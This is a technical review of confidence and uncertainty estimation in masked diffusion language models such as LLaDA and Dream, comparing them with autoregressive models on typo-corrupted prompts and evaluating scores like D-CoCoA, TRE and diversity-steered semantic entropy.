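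Nie and colleagues had a more suitable pair of models from developing LLaDA. They trained autoregressive models on the same data as their diffusion models, and the one with a billion parameters also had the same architecture as its diffusion counterpart. They tested these models on six tasks, including GSM8K and the MMLU exam questions, but reported only their performance and didn't examine their confidence.

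## Confidence when the prompt contains errors

Diffusion models seem well suited to prompts with typing errors. An autoregressive model processes a misspelled word without access to the words that follow, so its internal state at that position can't use them to infer what the user meant. A diffusion model can use the whole prompt at every position, and it processes the prompt again at each denoising step. If context on both sides leads to better-grounded probabilities, the diffusion model should either recover the intended question or become less confident.

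There are two reasons to doubt that diffusion models handle errors in the prompt much better than autoregressive models. First, Nie and colleagues mask only the response during fine-tuning and generation, so a misspelled word in the prompt stays in place through every generation step. The training loss also ignores visible tokens, so the network isn't directly trained to correct them. Second, an autoregressive model has processed the whole prompt by the time it writes its first token, so its disadvantage is smaller than it looks. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that many language models still perform notably well when nearly every word in the prompt has its letters shuffled.

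### Heavy corruption

Yadav and colleagues corrupted prompts in nine ways, such as swapping neighbouring letters or deleting words, and at several rates, for a total of 32 conditions. At a rate of 15%, letter swaps can turn "What is the capital" into "Wha tis hte cpaital". The table shows what share of its clean-prompt accuracy each model lost on average.

| Task | LLaDA-8B | LLaMA-3-8B | Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
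|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32% | 41% | 35% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 31% | 47% | 37% | 32% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 35% | 20% | 20% |

LLaDA lost less accuracy than LLaMA-3 on all three tasks, but Dream had no such advantage over Qwen and did significantly worse on GSM8K. Two-sided context therefore doesn't guarantee robust accuracy. The loss also depends on the kind of error. On GSM8K, letter swaps cut LLaDA's accuracy by about half, while shuffling nearby words cut it by about 6%.

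At a 30% corruption rate, the diffusion models' confidence stayed at or above 0.93 even though their accuracy fell sharply. The autoregressive models' confidence fell along with their accuracy. A fixed confidence threshold chosen on clean prompts would therefore let through many more of the diffusion models' errors. The effect of letter swaps on AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, varied from model to model.

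Thresholds can fail under much milder noise. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that classify short texts, such as news headlines, with thresholds meant to guarantee a given accuracy among the accepted answers. For one model, typos broke the guarantee even though overall accuracy changed by only half a percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. Ranking seems less fragile, at least in autoregressive models. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) tested 19 uncertainty scores on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini with one or two character errors in each question. Most scores kept nearly the same prediction rejection ratio.

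Yadav and colleagues also tried to repair the prompt before generation. They computed the leave-one-out confidence of each prompt token, masked the least likely ones, and had the diffusion model fill the gaps. On 200 GSM8K problems with keyboard errors, LLaDA's accuracy was 49.5% without repair and 50.0% with the best variant, a difference of one problem. Masking every token with a probability below 0.10 changed 17.5 tokens per prompt and lowered accuracy to 39.5%.

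They attribute the failure to diffusion models giving even misspelled tokens a probability near 1. That doesn't fit the second result, since the procedure could only mask tokens with a probability below 0.10 and evidently found many. The problem is more likely that correct tokens can also have low probabilities. In a word problem, for example, the surrounding text rarely determines a person's name or the number of apples.

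### LLaDA on matched clean and corrupted problems

*Unsure but Certain*, published by the same researchers in August 2026, looked more closely at ranking. It tested the same four models on 400 GSM8K problems, both clean and with letter swaps at a rate of 15%, and scored the diffusion models by commitment confidence.

| LLaDA-8B | Clean prompts | Corrupted prompts | Corrupted, after temperature scaling |
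|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Mean confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 | about 0.5 |
| ECE | 0.428 | 0.610 | 0.133 |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 | 0.575 |

When the prompts contained errors, LLaDA's accuracy fell by almost 19 points, but its mean confidence fell by less than one point. On these corrupted prompts, its mean confidence was only 0.0022 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a system answered only the half of these prompts on which LLaDA was more confident, 57.5% of its answers would still be wrong, compared with 63% if it answered them all.

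Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error but, as always, left the order of answers unchanged. The correction is of almost no use here. The fitted temperature hit the upper limit of the search range, and an ECE of 0.133 with an accuracy of 37% means that the average rescaled confidence was at most 0.505. Since temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, nearly every answer must have ended up with a confidence of about one half.

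On corrupted prompts, LLaDA had a raw confidence above 0.95 on 99.2% of its errors, and LLaMA-3 on 2.2%. This gap is a poor guide to selective prediction, because temperature scaling cuts LLaDA's share to 0.4% without changing which answers it ranks highest. LLaMA-3 was also badly overconfident on these prompts, with an accuracy of 31.5% and an ECE of 0.576, not far below LLaDA's. Not every diffusion model stays as confident as LLaDA when the prompt is corrupted. The share of Dream's errors with a confidence above 0.95 fell from 77.8% on clean prompts to 18.0% on corrupted ones.

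Letter swaps may harm LLaDA's ability to rank its answers less than the drop in AUROC from 0.666 to 0.575 suggests. The main experiment swapped letters at a rate of 15%, which gave the lowest AUROC of the rates tested. The AUROC was 0.627 at 5%, 0.614 at 10%, 0.575 at 15% and 0.671 at 30%, so at 30% LLaDA ranked its answers as well as on clean prompts. Four different random draws of letter swaps at 15% gave an average AUROC of 0.600. With 400 problems, the 95% confidence interval around 0.575 runs from 0.517 to 0.633, so chance may explain some of this variation.

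The letter swaps also changed numbers. Only 46% of the corrupted prompts kept all their numbers intact, so in the others LLaDA may have correctly solved an altered problem and been marked wrong. This exaggerates the loss of accuracy but doesn't explain the poor ranking, because the AUROC was 0.550 even on the prompts with intact numbers.

A further test used real misspellings from a list compiled by Wikipedia and left all numbers intact. LLaDA's AUROC fell from 0.666 to 0.633, a milder drop. However, its accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 56.0% on clean prompts in the main experiment. Misspellings don't make arithmetic easier, so the two runs must differ in some other setting, and the misspellings may not have caused the drop in AUROC.

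*Unsure but Certain* explains the high confidence with the idea from Li and colleagues that a diffusion model's confidence measures internal consistency. On this account, the model turns a garbled prompt into a coherent but different problem, solves that one, and is confident because the solution hangs together. To test the idea, the researchers had LLaDA and LLaMA-3 rewrite the garbled problems they had got wrong and then solve their own clean versions. The figures cover errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9:

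| | LLaDA-8B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers restored correctly | 74% | 69% |
| New solution correct | 23% | 23% |
| New solution repeats the first error | 27% | 27% |

The same wrong answer came back 27% of the time, less often than it should if a stable misreading caused most of the errors. About half of the new solutions matched neither the correct answer nor the first error. According to the paper, the models differ only in whether their confidence reflects the problem with the prompt, but LLaMA-3's confidence barely reflects it either, averaging 0.887 on wrong answers and 0.901 on right ones. The data are also inconsistent, since the test counts 232 LLaDA errors in 400 problems, which implies an accuracy of 42%, not 37%.

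### Whether errors cost diffusion models more

According to *Unsure but Certain*, diffusion confidence loses more of its ranking ability under noise than autoregressive confidence does. The paper's own AUROC figures don't support this:

| Model | Clean prompts | Corrupted prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.089 |
| Dream-7B | 0.565 | 0.540 | 0.025 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.741 | 0.628 | 0.113 |
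| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.624 | 0.612 | 0.012 |
| Autoregressive average minus diffusion average | 0.068 | 0.063 | |

The autoregressive models' average ranking ability was higher than the diffusion models' by 0.068 on clean prompts and by 0.063 on corrupted ones. LLaMA-3, which is autoregressive, lost the most of the four models. The claim that errors hurt the diffusion models more therefore holds only in relative terms. Measured as a distance from 0.5, the diffusion models lost half of their average ranking ability and the autoregressive models lost a third, partly because the diffusion models started closer to 0.5.

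Both diffusion models scored close to chance, and both autoregressive models scored somewhat above it. This difference is uncertain, because only one of the four pairings of a diffusion model with an autoregressive one showed a statistically significant gap, which was LLaMA-3's lead of 0.088 over Dream.

The comparison also depends heavily on LLaMA-3's AUROC on clean prompts, which the paper gives as 0.741 but the same researchers had reported as 0.527 a month earlier. With 0.527, the autoregressive average on clean prompts would be 0.576, below the diffusion average of 0.615. The diffusion models would then be ahead on clean prompts and behind on prompts that contain errors, as the paper claims. But LLaMA-3 would also rank its answers better when prompts contain errors than when they are clean, which is hard to believe. The 0.741 figure is also more plausible because Li and colleagues measured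 0.737 for the slightly newer Llama 3.1.

Besides the possible grading fault in the earlier study, different limits on response length may explain the discrepancy. The earlier study allowed 512 tokens on GSM8K, and the later one mentions a smaller limit. A smaller limit would cut off long solutions, and if these tend to have low confidence, the AUROC would rise.

When prompts contained letter swaps, LLaDA solved 35% of problems in the earlier study's repair test and 37% in the later study. LLaMA-3 solved roughly 14% in the earlier study, averaged over several corruption rates, and 31.5% in the later one. Since only LLaMA-3's accuracy rose much, something specific to its runs seems to have changed, such as the prompt or the grading program. The earlier study also corrupted the instructions, including the one about how to mark the final answer. If the later study left them intact, that could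 account for part of the increase.

### Recovering the ranking

Probes can detect prompt errors from the internal states of all four models. Yadav and colleagues trained probes to tell corrupted tokens from clean ones, and the best probe for each model was more than 93% accurate in every condition tested. In the later study, a probe on LLaDA's hidden states separated clean from corrupted prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.996. Tokenizers often split misspelled words into unusual tokens that a simple classifier could recognise, so these results don't show that the models understand the errors.

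Detecting errors in a prompt is also different from detecting a wrong answer. The researchers converted the output of a typo detector into a confidence score for the corrupted problems. The score was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.012, but its AUROC of 0.533 was barely above chance. Every prompt in the test contained errors, so detecting them did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

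*Unsure but Certain* introduced a "latent correctness readout", a probe trained to predict whether LLaDA's answer is right. For each answer, the researchers averaged the frozen model's hidden states at one layer over the answer's tokens, which gave 4,096 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to these averages, using 200 corrupted problems with known answers.

On the 400 test problems, the readout had an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.575 for commitment confidence. When the model answered only the half of the problems with the highest readout scores, its error rate was 49.5%. So the hidden states contain information about correctness that the token probabilities don't. The same is true of LLaMA-3, an autoregressive model, where a readout raised the AUROC on corrupted prompts from 0.628 to 0.721.

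Some of that information is about the question rather than the answer. When the researchers trained the readout on clean and corrupted prompts together, its AUROC rose to 0.720. A version that read only the prompt, before any answer existed, reached 0.647. About half of the gain over commitment confidence therefore came from recognising which questions LLaDA was likely to get wrong. A score based on the prompt alone can thus help decide which questions to answer, which contradicts the paper's argument that such a score can't help with abstention. It still can't be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

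The readout raised the AUROC by 0.082 to 0.215 on five of eleven benchmarks, including GSM8K, TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge. It gave no gain on the other six, most of which test common sense, and it lowered the AUROC by 0.070 on WinoGrande. A readout trained on GSM8K with letter swaps also worked for keyboard errors and inserted characters, but it needed new labelled examples to help on ARC-Challenge. Across four random draws of letter swaps on GSM8K, the gain averaged 0.073, but in one draw the readout did worse than commitment confidence.

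The researchers also shifted LLaDA's hidden states in the direction that the readout associates with correct answers and had the model generate again, but accuracy didn't change. The readout can help detect wrong answers, but not correct them this way.

The researchers trained a small set of added weights so that LLaDA's predictions on a corrupted prompt matched its original predictions on the clean version. Accuracy rose from 37% to 49% on a test of 100 problems, but only from 37.2% to 40.5% on the 400 used for the ranking results. On the larger test, the training recovered less than a fifth of the lost accuracy but about two thirds of the lost AUROC, which rose from 0.575 to 0.637. The paper nevertheless concludes that the training recovers most of the lost accuracy but not the ranking. The ranking gain may partly be chance, since the confidence interval of the improvement included zero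 for a variant with nearly the same AUROC.

Sampling more answers worked better than any of these methods:

| Score for LLaDA on corrupted GSM8K prompts | Extra answers generated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment confidence | 0 | 0.575 |
| Correctness readout | 0 | 0.665 |
| Agreement with extra samples | 1 | 0.711 |
| Readout combined with agreement | 1 | 0.754 |
| Agreement with extra samples | 2 | 0.771 |
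| Agreement with extra samples | 10 | 0.842 |

With one extra sample, the score has only two possible values, because the second answer either matches the first or doesn't. An AUROC of 0.711 therefore means right answers recurred about 42 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Combining the readout with a single extra sample helped, but with three or more samples, agreement alone did better. Each extra sample requires another full denoising run, so the readout is mainly useful when there is time for only one or two answers.

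## Uncertainty read from the denoising steps

Agreement among extra samples best predicted LLaDA's errors on corrupted prompts, but generating those samples takes a lot of computation. A single run already produces many intermediate texts. If these carried the same information as separate samples, diffusion models would offer an uncertainty estimate that needs almost no extra computation, which autoregressive models lack. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested several scores based on the denoising steps, none of which needs training data or changes to the model.

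### Signals from a single run

At each denoising step, the network has a best guess for every position. Filling all the masks with these guesses gives a complete draft, although the sampler commits only some of the guessed tokens. Suppose a prompt asks where the 1976 Summer Olympics took place, and the sampler commits one token per step:

| Step | Draft | Token committed | Tokens remasked |
|---|---|---|---|
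| 1 | Munich, Germany. | the comma | 3 |
| 2 | Munich, Germany. | the full stop | 2 |
| 3 | Munich, Canada. | Canada | 1 |
| 4 | Montreal, Canada. | Montreal | 0 |

Five statistics describe such a run, and a higher value of each suggests more uncertainty:

| Signal | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy | average entropy of the token distributions over all steps and positions | depends on the distributions |
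| Number of calls | passes through the network | 4 |
| Remasked tokens | average number of predictions that the sampler masks again per step | 1.5 |
| Prediction flips | changes of best guess between steps, divided by answer length | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Average dissimilarity | average difference in meaning between the drafts and the final answer | 3/4 = 0.75 |

With $\tilde{y}_t$ for the draft at step $t$ and $y$ for the final answer, the average dissimilarity is

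$$u_{\mathrm{AD}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(\tilde{y}_t, y).$$

The example sets $D$ to 1 for any difference in meaning. In the experiments, $D$ came from a small language model that rates how similar two texts are on a scale from 0 to 1.

These signals measure different things. A change from "big" to "large" counts as a flip but barely affects dissimilarity. Entropy can be high even at positions where the best guess never changes. The number of calls and the number of remasked tokens depend on the sampler. If the sampler commits a fixed number of tokens per step, both numbers are the same for every answer of a given length, so they can't indicate confidence. Vazhentsev and colleagues used a sampler that commits more tokens at once when the network's confidence is high, so an uncertain answer takes more calls.

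They tested the signals on four models and eight datasets. The table shows the mean prediction rejection ratio (PRR):

| Signal | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Number of calls | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Remasked tokens | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Prediction flips | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Average dissimilarity, whole text | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

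All five measures carry some information, and trajectory entropy is the most reliable. Average dissimilarity matches it only on Dream. Commitment confidence, which uses only each token's probability when the sampler committed it, had PRRs of 0.30 to 0.38 on the same models. So on average, none of the five clearly beats it.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, most of the models finish in one step, so there are no earlier drafts to compare or flips to count. For LLaDA-1.5, the number of calls and the number of flips each had a PRR of 0.02, and dissimilarity had a PRR of −0.05. Trajectory entropy still had a PRR of 0.47. This matched commitment confidence because both describe the same distribution when there is one step. Dream was an exception, with a PRR of 0.71 for dissimilarity on MMLU.

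On GSM8K, the number of calls was useful for all four models, with PRRs from 0.28 to 0.39. This may partly reflect length, since a longer solution fills more blocks and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Dissimilarity over the whole text had a PRR between −0.09 and 0.09 on the same problems. One likely reason is that a model that rates similarity of meaning gives two solutions a high score even if one ends in 68 and the other in 72. Early drafts of a long solution may also be rough whether or not the final answer is right.

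Giving more weight to early drafts can help. Vazhentsev and colleagues multiplied each dissimilarity by the share of denoising remaining, so answers that settle late get higher uncertainty scores. When they compared drafts within each block for LLaDA-1.5, the weighting raised the PRR on GSM8K from −0.15 to 0.22 and the mean over all datasets from 0.14 to 0.23. For dissimilarity over the whole text, the mean rose only from 0.20 to 0.21.

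### What the dissimilarity theorem proves

Vazhentsev and colleagues also prove a theorem that links dissimilarity to the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ used in training. It sets $D$ to 1 if a draft differs in meaning from the answer and to 0 otherwise. For a perfectly calibrated model,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_{\mathrm{AD}}\right] \le \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

The average is over prompts and answers from the data, with a random selection of each answer's tokens masked. Perfect calibration here requires the model's distribution over complete answers to equal the true one, given the prompt and any partly masked answer. This is a stronger condition than agreement between confidence and accuracy.

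The proof has four steps:

1. With this choice of $D$, the expected dissimilarity is the chance that a draft differs in meaning from the real answer, averaged over noise levels.
2. If the model gives its draft a probability $p$, calibration means that the real answer is some other text with probability $1-p$.
3. Any probability satisfies $1-p \le -\ln p$. Since the draft is the most probable completion, $-\ln p$ is at most the average of the same quantity over all completions, which is the entropy of the missing text.
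4. The joint entropy of several tokens is at most the sum of their separate entropies. For a calibrated model, that sum is the expected negative log-probability of the masked tokens. The training loss multiplies this by $1/t$, where $t$ is the masking rate. Because $1/t$ is at least 1, the loss is at least as large.

The proof treats the draft as the most probable complete answer, but the software picks the most probable token at each position separately, so it may mix "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". The bound still holds because the chance that a draft contains any wrong token is at most the sum of the chances of an error at each position, and each of these is at most the entropy at that position.

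The theorem gives little support for using dissimilarity to detect errors, for four reasons. First, it assumes that the model is calibrated, which rules out the most dangerous errors. A model that has learned a misconception may include it in the first draft and keep it to the end, so that the dissimilarity is zero but the answer is wrong. A calibrated model can't do this regularly, but LLaDA was nearly certain of its trivia answers even when most of them were wrong. Vazhentsev and colleagues extend the theorem to miscalibrated models by adding to the bound a term $\epsilon$, the average gap between the model's probability for its draft and the true probability. Computing this gap requires knowing the true distribution.

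Second, the score compares drafts with the model's own final output, but the theorem only limits how often drafts differ from the true answer $y$ in the data. The theorem also uses randomly masked answers, whereas a real sampler commits its most confident tokens first.

Third, the result is an average over the whole dataset. It doesn't imply that wrong answers have higher dissimilarity than right ones, which ranking requires. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that the result gives no guarantee for individual generations.

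Finally, the bound is uninformative for long answers, because dissimilarity can't exceed 1 but the loss adds up over all the tokens. If a 100-token answer has an average loss of 0.1 per token, the bound is 10. The evidence for dissimilarity as an uncertainty score therefore has to come from experiments.

### D-CoCoA

In those experiments, dissimilarity worked best when combined with token probabilities. CoCoA, a method for autoregressive models, multiplies a probability-based uncertainty score by the average disagreement between the answer and several sampled alternatives. Vazhentsev and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models by replacing the samples with drafts. Their method, D-CoCoA, has two forms.

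The local form multiplies the average negative log-probability at commitment by the dissimilarity within each block:

$$u_{\text{D-CoCoA-L}} = \mathrm{CommitNLL} \times u_{\text{AD-Block}}.$$

The global form starts from the Monte Carlo bound divided by the answer length $L$, and multiplies it by the number of calls and the dissimilarity over the whole text:

$$u_{\text{D-CoCoA-G}} = \frac{\mathrm{MCNLL}}{L} \times \text{number of calls} \times u_{\text{AD-Full}}.$$

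A product can combine two signals that miss different errors. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4 throughout a run. Every draft contains "Canberra", so dissimilarity is zero, and only the commitment probability of 0.6 shows that the model is uncertain. In another run, the model may change its answer several times and then commit a token with a probability of 0.95, so only the changes between drafts show the uncertainty. However, if one factor is close to zero, the product can be small even when the other factor clearly indicates uncertainty.

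The next table compares the mean PRR of D-CoCoA, commitment confidence (its simplest competitor), and kernel language entropy. Kernel language entropy samples several answers, measures how similar each pair is in meaning, and computes how much the answers vary in meaning overall.

| Score | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability from the last step | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
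| Commitment confidence | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D-CoCoA, local | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D-CoCoA, global | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

For LLaDA-1.5, kernel language entropy was the best of the standard sampling methods, and local D-CoCoA came within 0.01 of it. The original CoCoA with sampled answers and the Monte Carlo bound was the strongest method overall, at 0.38.

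Most of local D-CoCoA's performance comes from commitment confidence. Adding dissimilarity raised the mean PRR by 0.08 for Dream, 0.02 for LLaDA-1.5, and 0.01 for ReFusion, and lowered it by 0.01 for DiffusionGemma. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smallest differences could be noise. Trajectory entropy alone did better than both forms of D-CoCoA on ReFusion and DiffusionGemma.

The effect of dissimilarity depends on the task. It raised the PRR for LLaDA-1.5 on TriviaQA from 0.43 to 0.53. On GSM8K, it lowered the PRR from 0.30 to 0.23 for LLaDA-1.5 and from 0.25 to 0.03 for DiffusionGemma. Commitment confidence alone would work better for a user who mainly wants to check arithmetic, at least for three of the four models.

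The global form gains more from combining its parts. For LLaDA-1.5, the mean PRR was 0.16 for the length-adjusted Monte Carlo bound, 0.21 for the number of calls and 0.20 for dissimilarity, but 0.33 for their product. Leaving out the number of calls lowered it to 0.28. The Monte Carlo bound may not be worth its 16 extra passes, since replacing it with commitment confidence gave the same mean of 0.33, with lower values on translation and higher ones on trivia and arithmetic.

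These scores measure more than whether a text reads well. Vazhentsev and colleagues checked this by scoring LLaDA-1.5's answers on how predictable they were to GPT-2, a small autoregressive model. This predictability score had a mean PRR of 0.05.

### Cost and calibration

Local D-CoCoA is cheap because it reuses the drafts and needs only the small similarity model to compare them. For LLaDA-1.5, the added computation per question, in trillions of arithmetic operations, was:

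| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 95 | 1,870 |
| CoCoA with samples and the Monte Carlo bound | 153 | 2,112 |
| D-CoCoA, local | 0.2 | 3.9 |

The saving in running time was roughly a hundredfold. Both comparisons leave out the computation needed to write the answer itself. If a sampling method draws ten extra answers, the total computation is about eleven times that of one answer. The overall saving from avoiding it is therefore closer to elevenfold, which is still large for a model that people choose for its speed.

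The paper also reports expected calibration error (ECE) and concludes that the diffusion-specific scores are the best calibrated overall. On LLaDA-1.5, average ECE was 0.14 for commitment confidence, 0.15 for local D-CoCoA, 0.19 for global D-CoCoA and 0.26 for kernel language entropy. However, SAR, a sampling method from the autoregressive literature, matched local D-CoCoA at 0.15, and global D-CoCoA did no better than sequence probability.

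Vazhentsev and colleagues computed ECE after rescaling each score so that its lowest value on the test set became 0 and its highest became 1, so these numbers don't show that the raw scores are trustworthy probabilities. With this rescaling, a single extreme answer can change the confidence assigned to all the others, and a user with one new answer would have to fix the range in advance. Yadav and colleagues, who didn't rescale in this way, found an ECE of 0.385 for the commitment probabilities of the original LLaDA, though on other tasks. The rescaled results are useful for comparing methods within Vazhentsev and colleagues' paper, but not for comparing diffusion models with autoregressive ones.

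### How the scores change for DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma has no Monte Carlo bound, so global D-CoCoA uses commitment confidence instead, which also removes the 16 extra passes. This model's sampler can revise accepted tokens and stop early, so the numbers of calls and remasked tokens reflect how hard it was for the text to converge.

For this model, single-run signals did at least as well on average as repeated sampling. Trajectory entropy had a mean PRR of 0.35 and global D-CoCoA 0.34. The best unsupervised sampling method was EigenScore, which measures how much the network's internal representations vary between sampled answers, and it had a mean PRR of 0.32. On GSM8K, the number of remasked tokens had a PRR of 0.56, compared with 0.29 for LLaDA-1.5, but EigenScore reached 0.72.

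The ranking of the signals also depends on the metric. Commitment confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than global D-CoCoA (0.635 against 0.631) but a lower mean PRR. No single signal is best for all four models, so the signals need to be tested again on each new diffusion model.

### TRE: entropy at the moment of commitment

In July 2026, a second group proposed a simpler score. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, add up the entropy of each token's distribution at the step when the sampler commits it, giving more weight to later steps:

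$$\mathrm{TRE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T}\sum_{i \in C_t} H_t(i).$$

TRE stands for temporal-weighted revealing entropy. $C_t$ is the set of positions committed at step $t$, counted from the start of the run, and $H_t(i)$ is the entropy at position $i$. A token with an entropy of 2 adds 0.2 to the score if the sampler commits it a tenth of the way through the run, and 2 if the sampler commits it at the last step.

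Weng and colleagues chose this formula after comparing right and wrong answers from LLaDA and Dream. The entropy of newly committed tokens was about the same for both groups early in denoising, but near the end it rose sharply for wrong answers and only modestly for right ones. This makes sense because the sampler commits easy tokens first and leaves hard ones until late.

A poor commitment can also make the remaining tokens harder to predict, even though committing a token reduces uncertainty about the others on average. Suppose a name starts with "Marie" with probability 0.45, always followed by "Curie", or with "John" with probability 0.55, followed by any of eight other equally likely surnames. The entropy of the surname is 1.83 nats at first. It falls to 1.14 on average if the sampler draws the first name from these probabilities, but a sampler that picks the likelier name commits "John",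 which raises the entropy to 2.08.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried weighting steps, but gave more weight to the early ones. The two choices are compatible because they weight different quantities. An early draft that already matches the final answer shows that the model reached that answer quickly, while high entropy at a late commitment shows that the model was still uncertain about a token near the end of denoising.

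Weng and colleagues tested TRE on TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that often require combining several facts) and CommonsenseQA, with up to 800 questions each and runs of 64 and 128 steps. The table gives the average AUROC over the six settings:

| Score | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TRE | 0.827 | 0.811 |
| TraceDet, a trained detector | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| EigenScore | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| Lexical similarity between samples | 0.601 | 0.665 |
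| Semantic entropy | 0.559 | 0.628 |

TRE needs no labelled examples and only one run. It clearly beat TraceDet, the trained detector, on LLaDA and roughly matched it on Dream. On Dream, TraceDet was still ahead on CommonsenseQA by about 0.06 to 0.07.

The reasons for TRE's success are less clear than the paper suggests. The weighting by step, which gives the method its name, contributes little. Using equal weights instead lowered LLaDA's AUROC from 0.822 to 0.811 on TriviaQA and from 0.856 to 0.851 on HotpotQA, and left it at 0.790 on CommonsenseQA. Without the weighting, TRE is close to commitment confidence, but it uses entropy instead of log-probability and a sum instead of an average.

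TRE may perform well largely because it is a sum. Weng and colleagues found that it did much better than the entropy of tokens still masked, which had an AUROC of 0.639 on TriviaQA, and they attributed this to measuring uncertainty when tokens are committed. But the alternatives in that test were averages, while TRE is a total that tends to grow with the number of uncertain tokens in the answer. If wrong answers are longer, TRE would partly measure length. Weng and colleagues argue, reasonably, that committing more uncertain content is itself a risk, but they did not test an average over committed tokens with the same weights, or answer length alone. The moment of commitment also mattered less on HotpotQA, where the average entropy of tokens already in place reached an AUROC of 0.840, close to TRE's 0.856.

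Some errors in the published examples are easy to spot. LLaDA and Dream produced strings such as "Kykonos", "ThesmPs" and "Grant Sunab", which look like mismatched fragments. High entropy at the last few steps is a natural sign of such failures. Fluent, familiar falsehoods would be harder to detect, and Weng and colleagues note that TRE may miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

Weng and colleagues' grading method may also have made the task easier. GPT-4o mini judged each answer, then judged the ones it had marked wrong a second time. If the two judgements differed, they dropped the question, which removed some borderline cases.

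No published study compares TRE with D-CoCoA. Their reported results can't be compared directly because TRE's AUROC of about 0.8 comes from short factual answers, while D-CoCoA's PRR covers eight tasks that include summaries and translations. Running both on the same answers, with commitment confidence and answer length as baselines, would show whether either adds much to the simplest score.

### Whether drafts can replace independent samples

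Independent samples estimate how the model's probability is divided among possible answers. In the example with "Canberra" at 0.6 and "Sydney" at 0.4, about four in ten samples would be "Sydney". A single run that always picks the most probable answer would produce "Canberra" in every draft. The drafts also depend on one another, because each contains the tokens that the sampler committed earlier and all lead to the same final answer, so forty drafts from one run are not equivalent to forty independent samples.

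Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the substitution directly by giving drafts to methods designed for samples. The table shows mean PRRs for kernel language entropy and for LUQ, which checks how well other texts support the sentences in an answer:

| Model | Kernel language entropy, samples | Kernel language entropy, drafts | LUQ, samples | LUQ, drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
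| Dream | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| ReFusion | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

In every case, drafts did much worse than samples. Comparing each draft with the final answer, as average dissimilarity does, usually worked better than comparing the drafts with each other. Drafts can show how soon a run reached its answer, but they are a poor estimate of how often another run would reach the same one.

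A few real samples can supply some of the missing information. When Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged draft dissimilarity with disagreement among independent samples, one extra sample raised local D-CoCoA's mean PRR on LLaDA-1.5 from 0.35 to 0.37. Two raised it to 0.38, and ten gave no further visible gain. On GSM8K, too, most of the benefit came from the first extra sample, which raised the PRR from 0.23 to 0.31. On TriviaQA, however, the PRR reached only 0.55 even with ten samples, below the 0.60 of kernel language entropy.

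Independent samples from a diffusion model have a weakness too, because they depend on the sampler as well as the network. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* proves that committing the most confident tokens first limits the entropy of the distribution over complete texts. Several samples might then agree partly because of the sampler, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. As a remedy, *A Tale of Two Temperatures* proposes applying the usual confidence rules less strictly, and finds that this makes the samples more varied.

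Greater variety can also improve error detection. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, made each new sample avoid meanings that earlier samples had already expressed. For a masked diffusion model, their sampler replaces the network's distribution $p$ at each step with a distribution $q$, where, up to normalisation,

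$$\log q = \log p - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(z, s).$$

$S$ is the set of answers sampled so far, $z$ is the current partial text with the proposed tokens filled in, and $E$ measures how strongly $z$ and an earlier answer $s$ entail each other. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the new answer further from the old ones. Standard entailment models are designed for complete sentences, so Park and Cho trained one to handle masks, changing only about 0.3% of its parameters.

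Steering on its own would make the model look more uncertain than it is. To correct for this, Park and Cho weight each sample by $p/q$, the ratio of its probability without steering to its probability with steering. An answer that steering made three times as likely counts a third as much. They then group the answers by meaning and compute semantic entropy from the weighted groups.

They tested LLaDA-8B and Llama 3 8B, among other models, with 16 samples per question. The table shows how well semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers, by AUROC:

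| Dataset | LLaDA, ordinary | LLaDA, steered | Llama 3, ordinary | Llama 3, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
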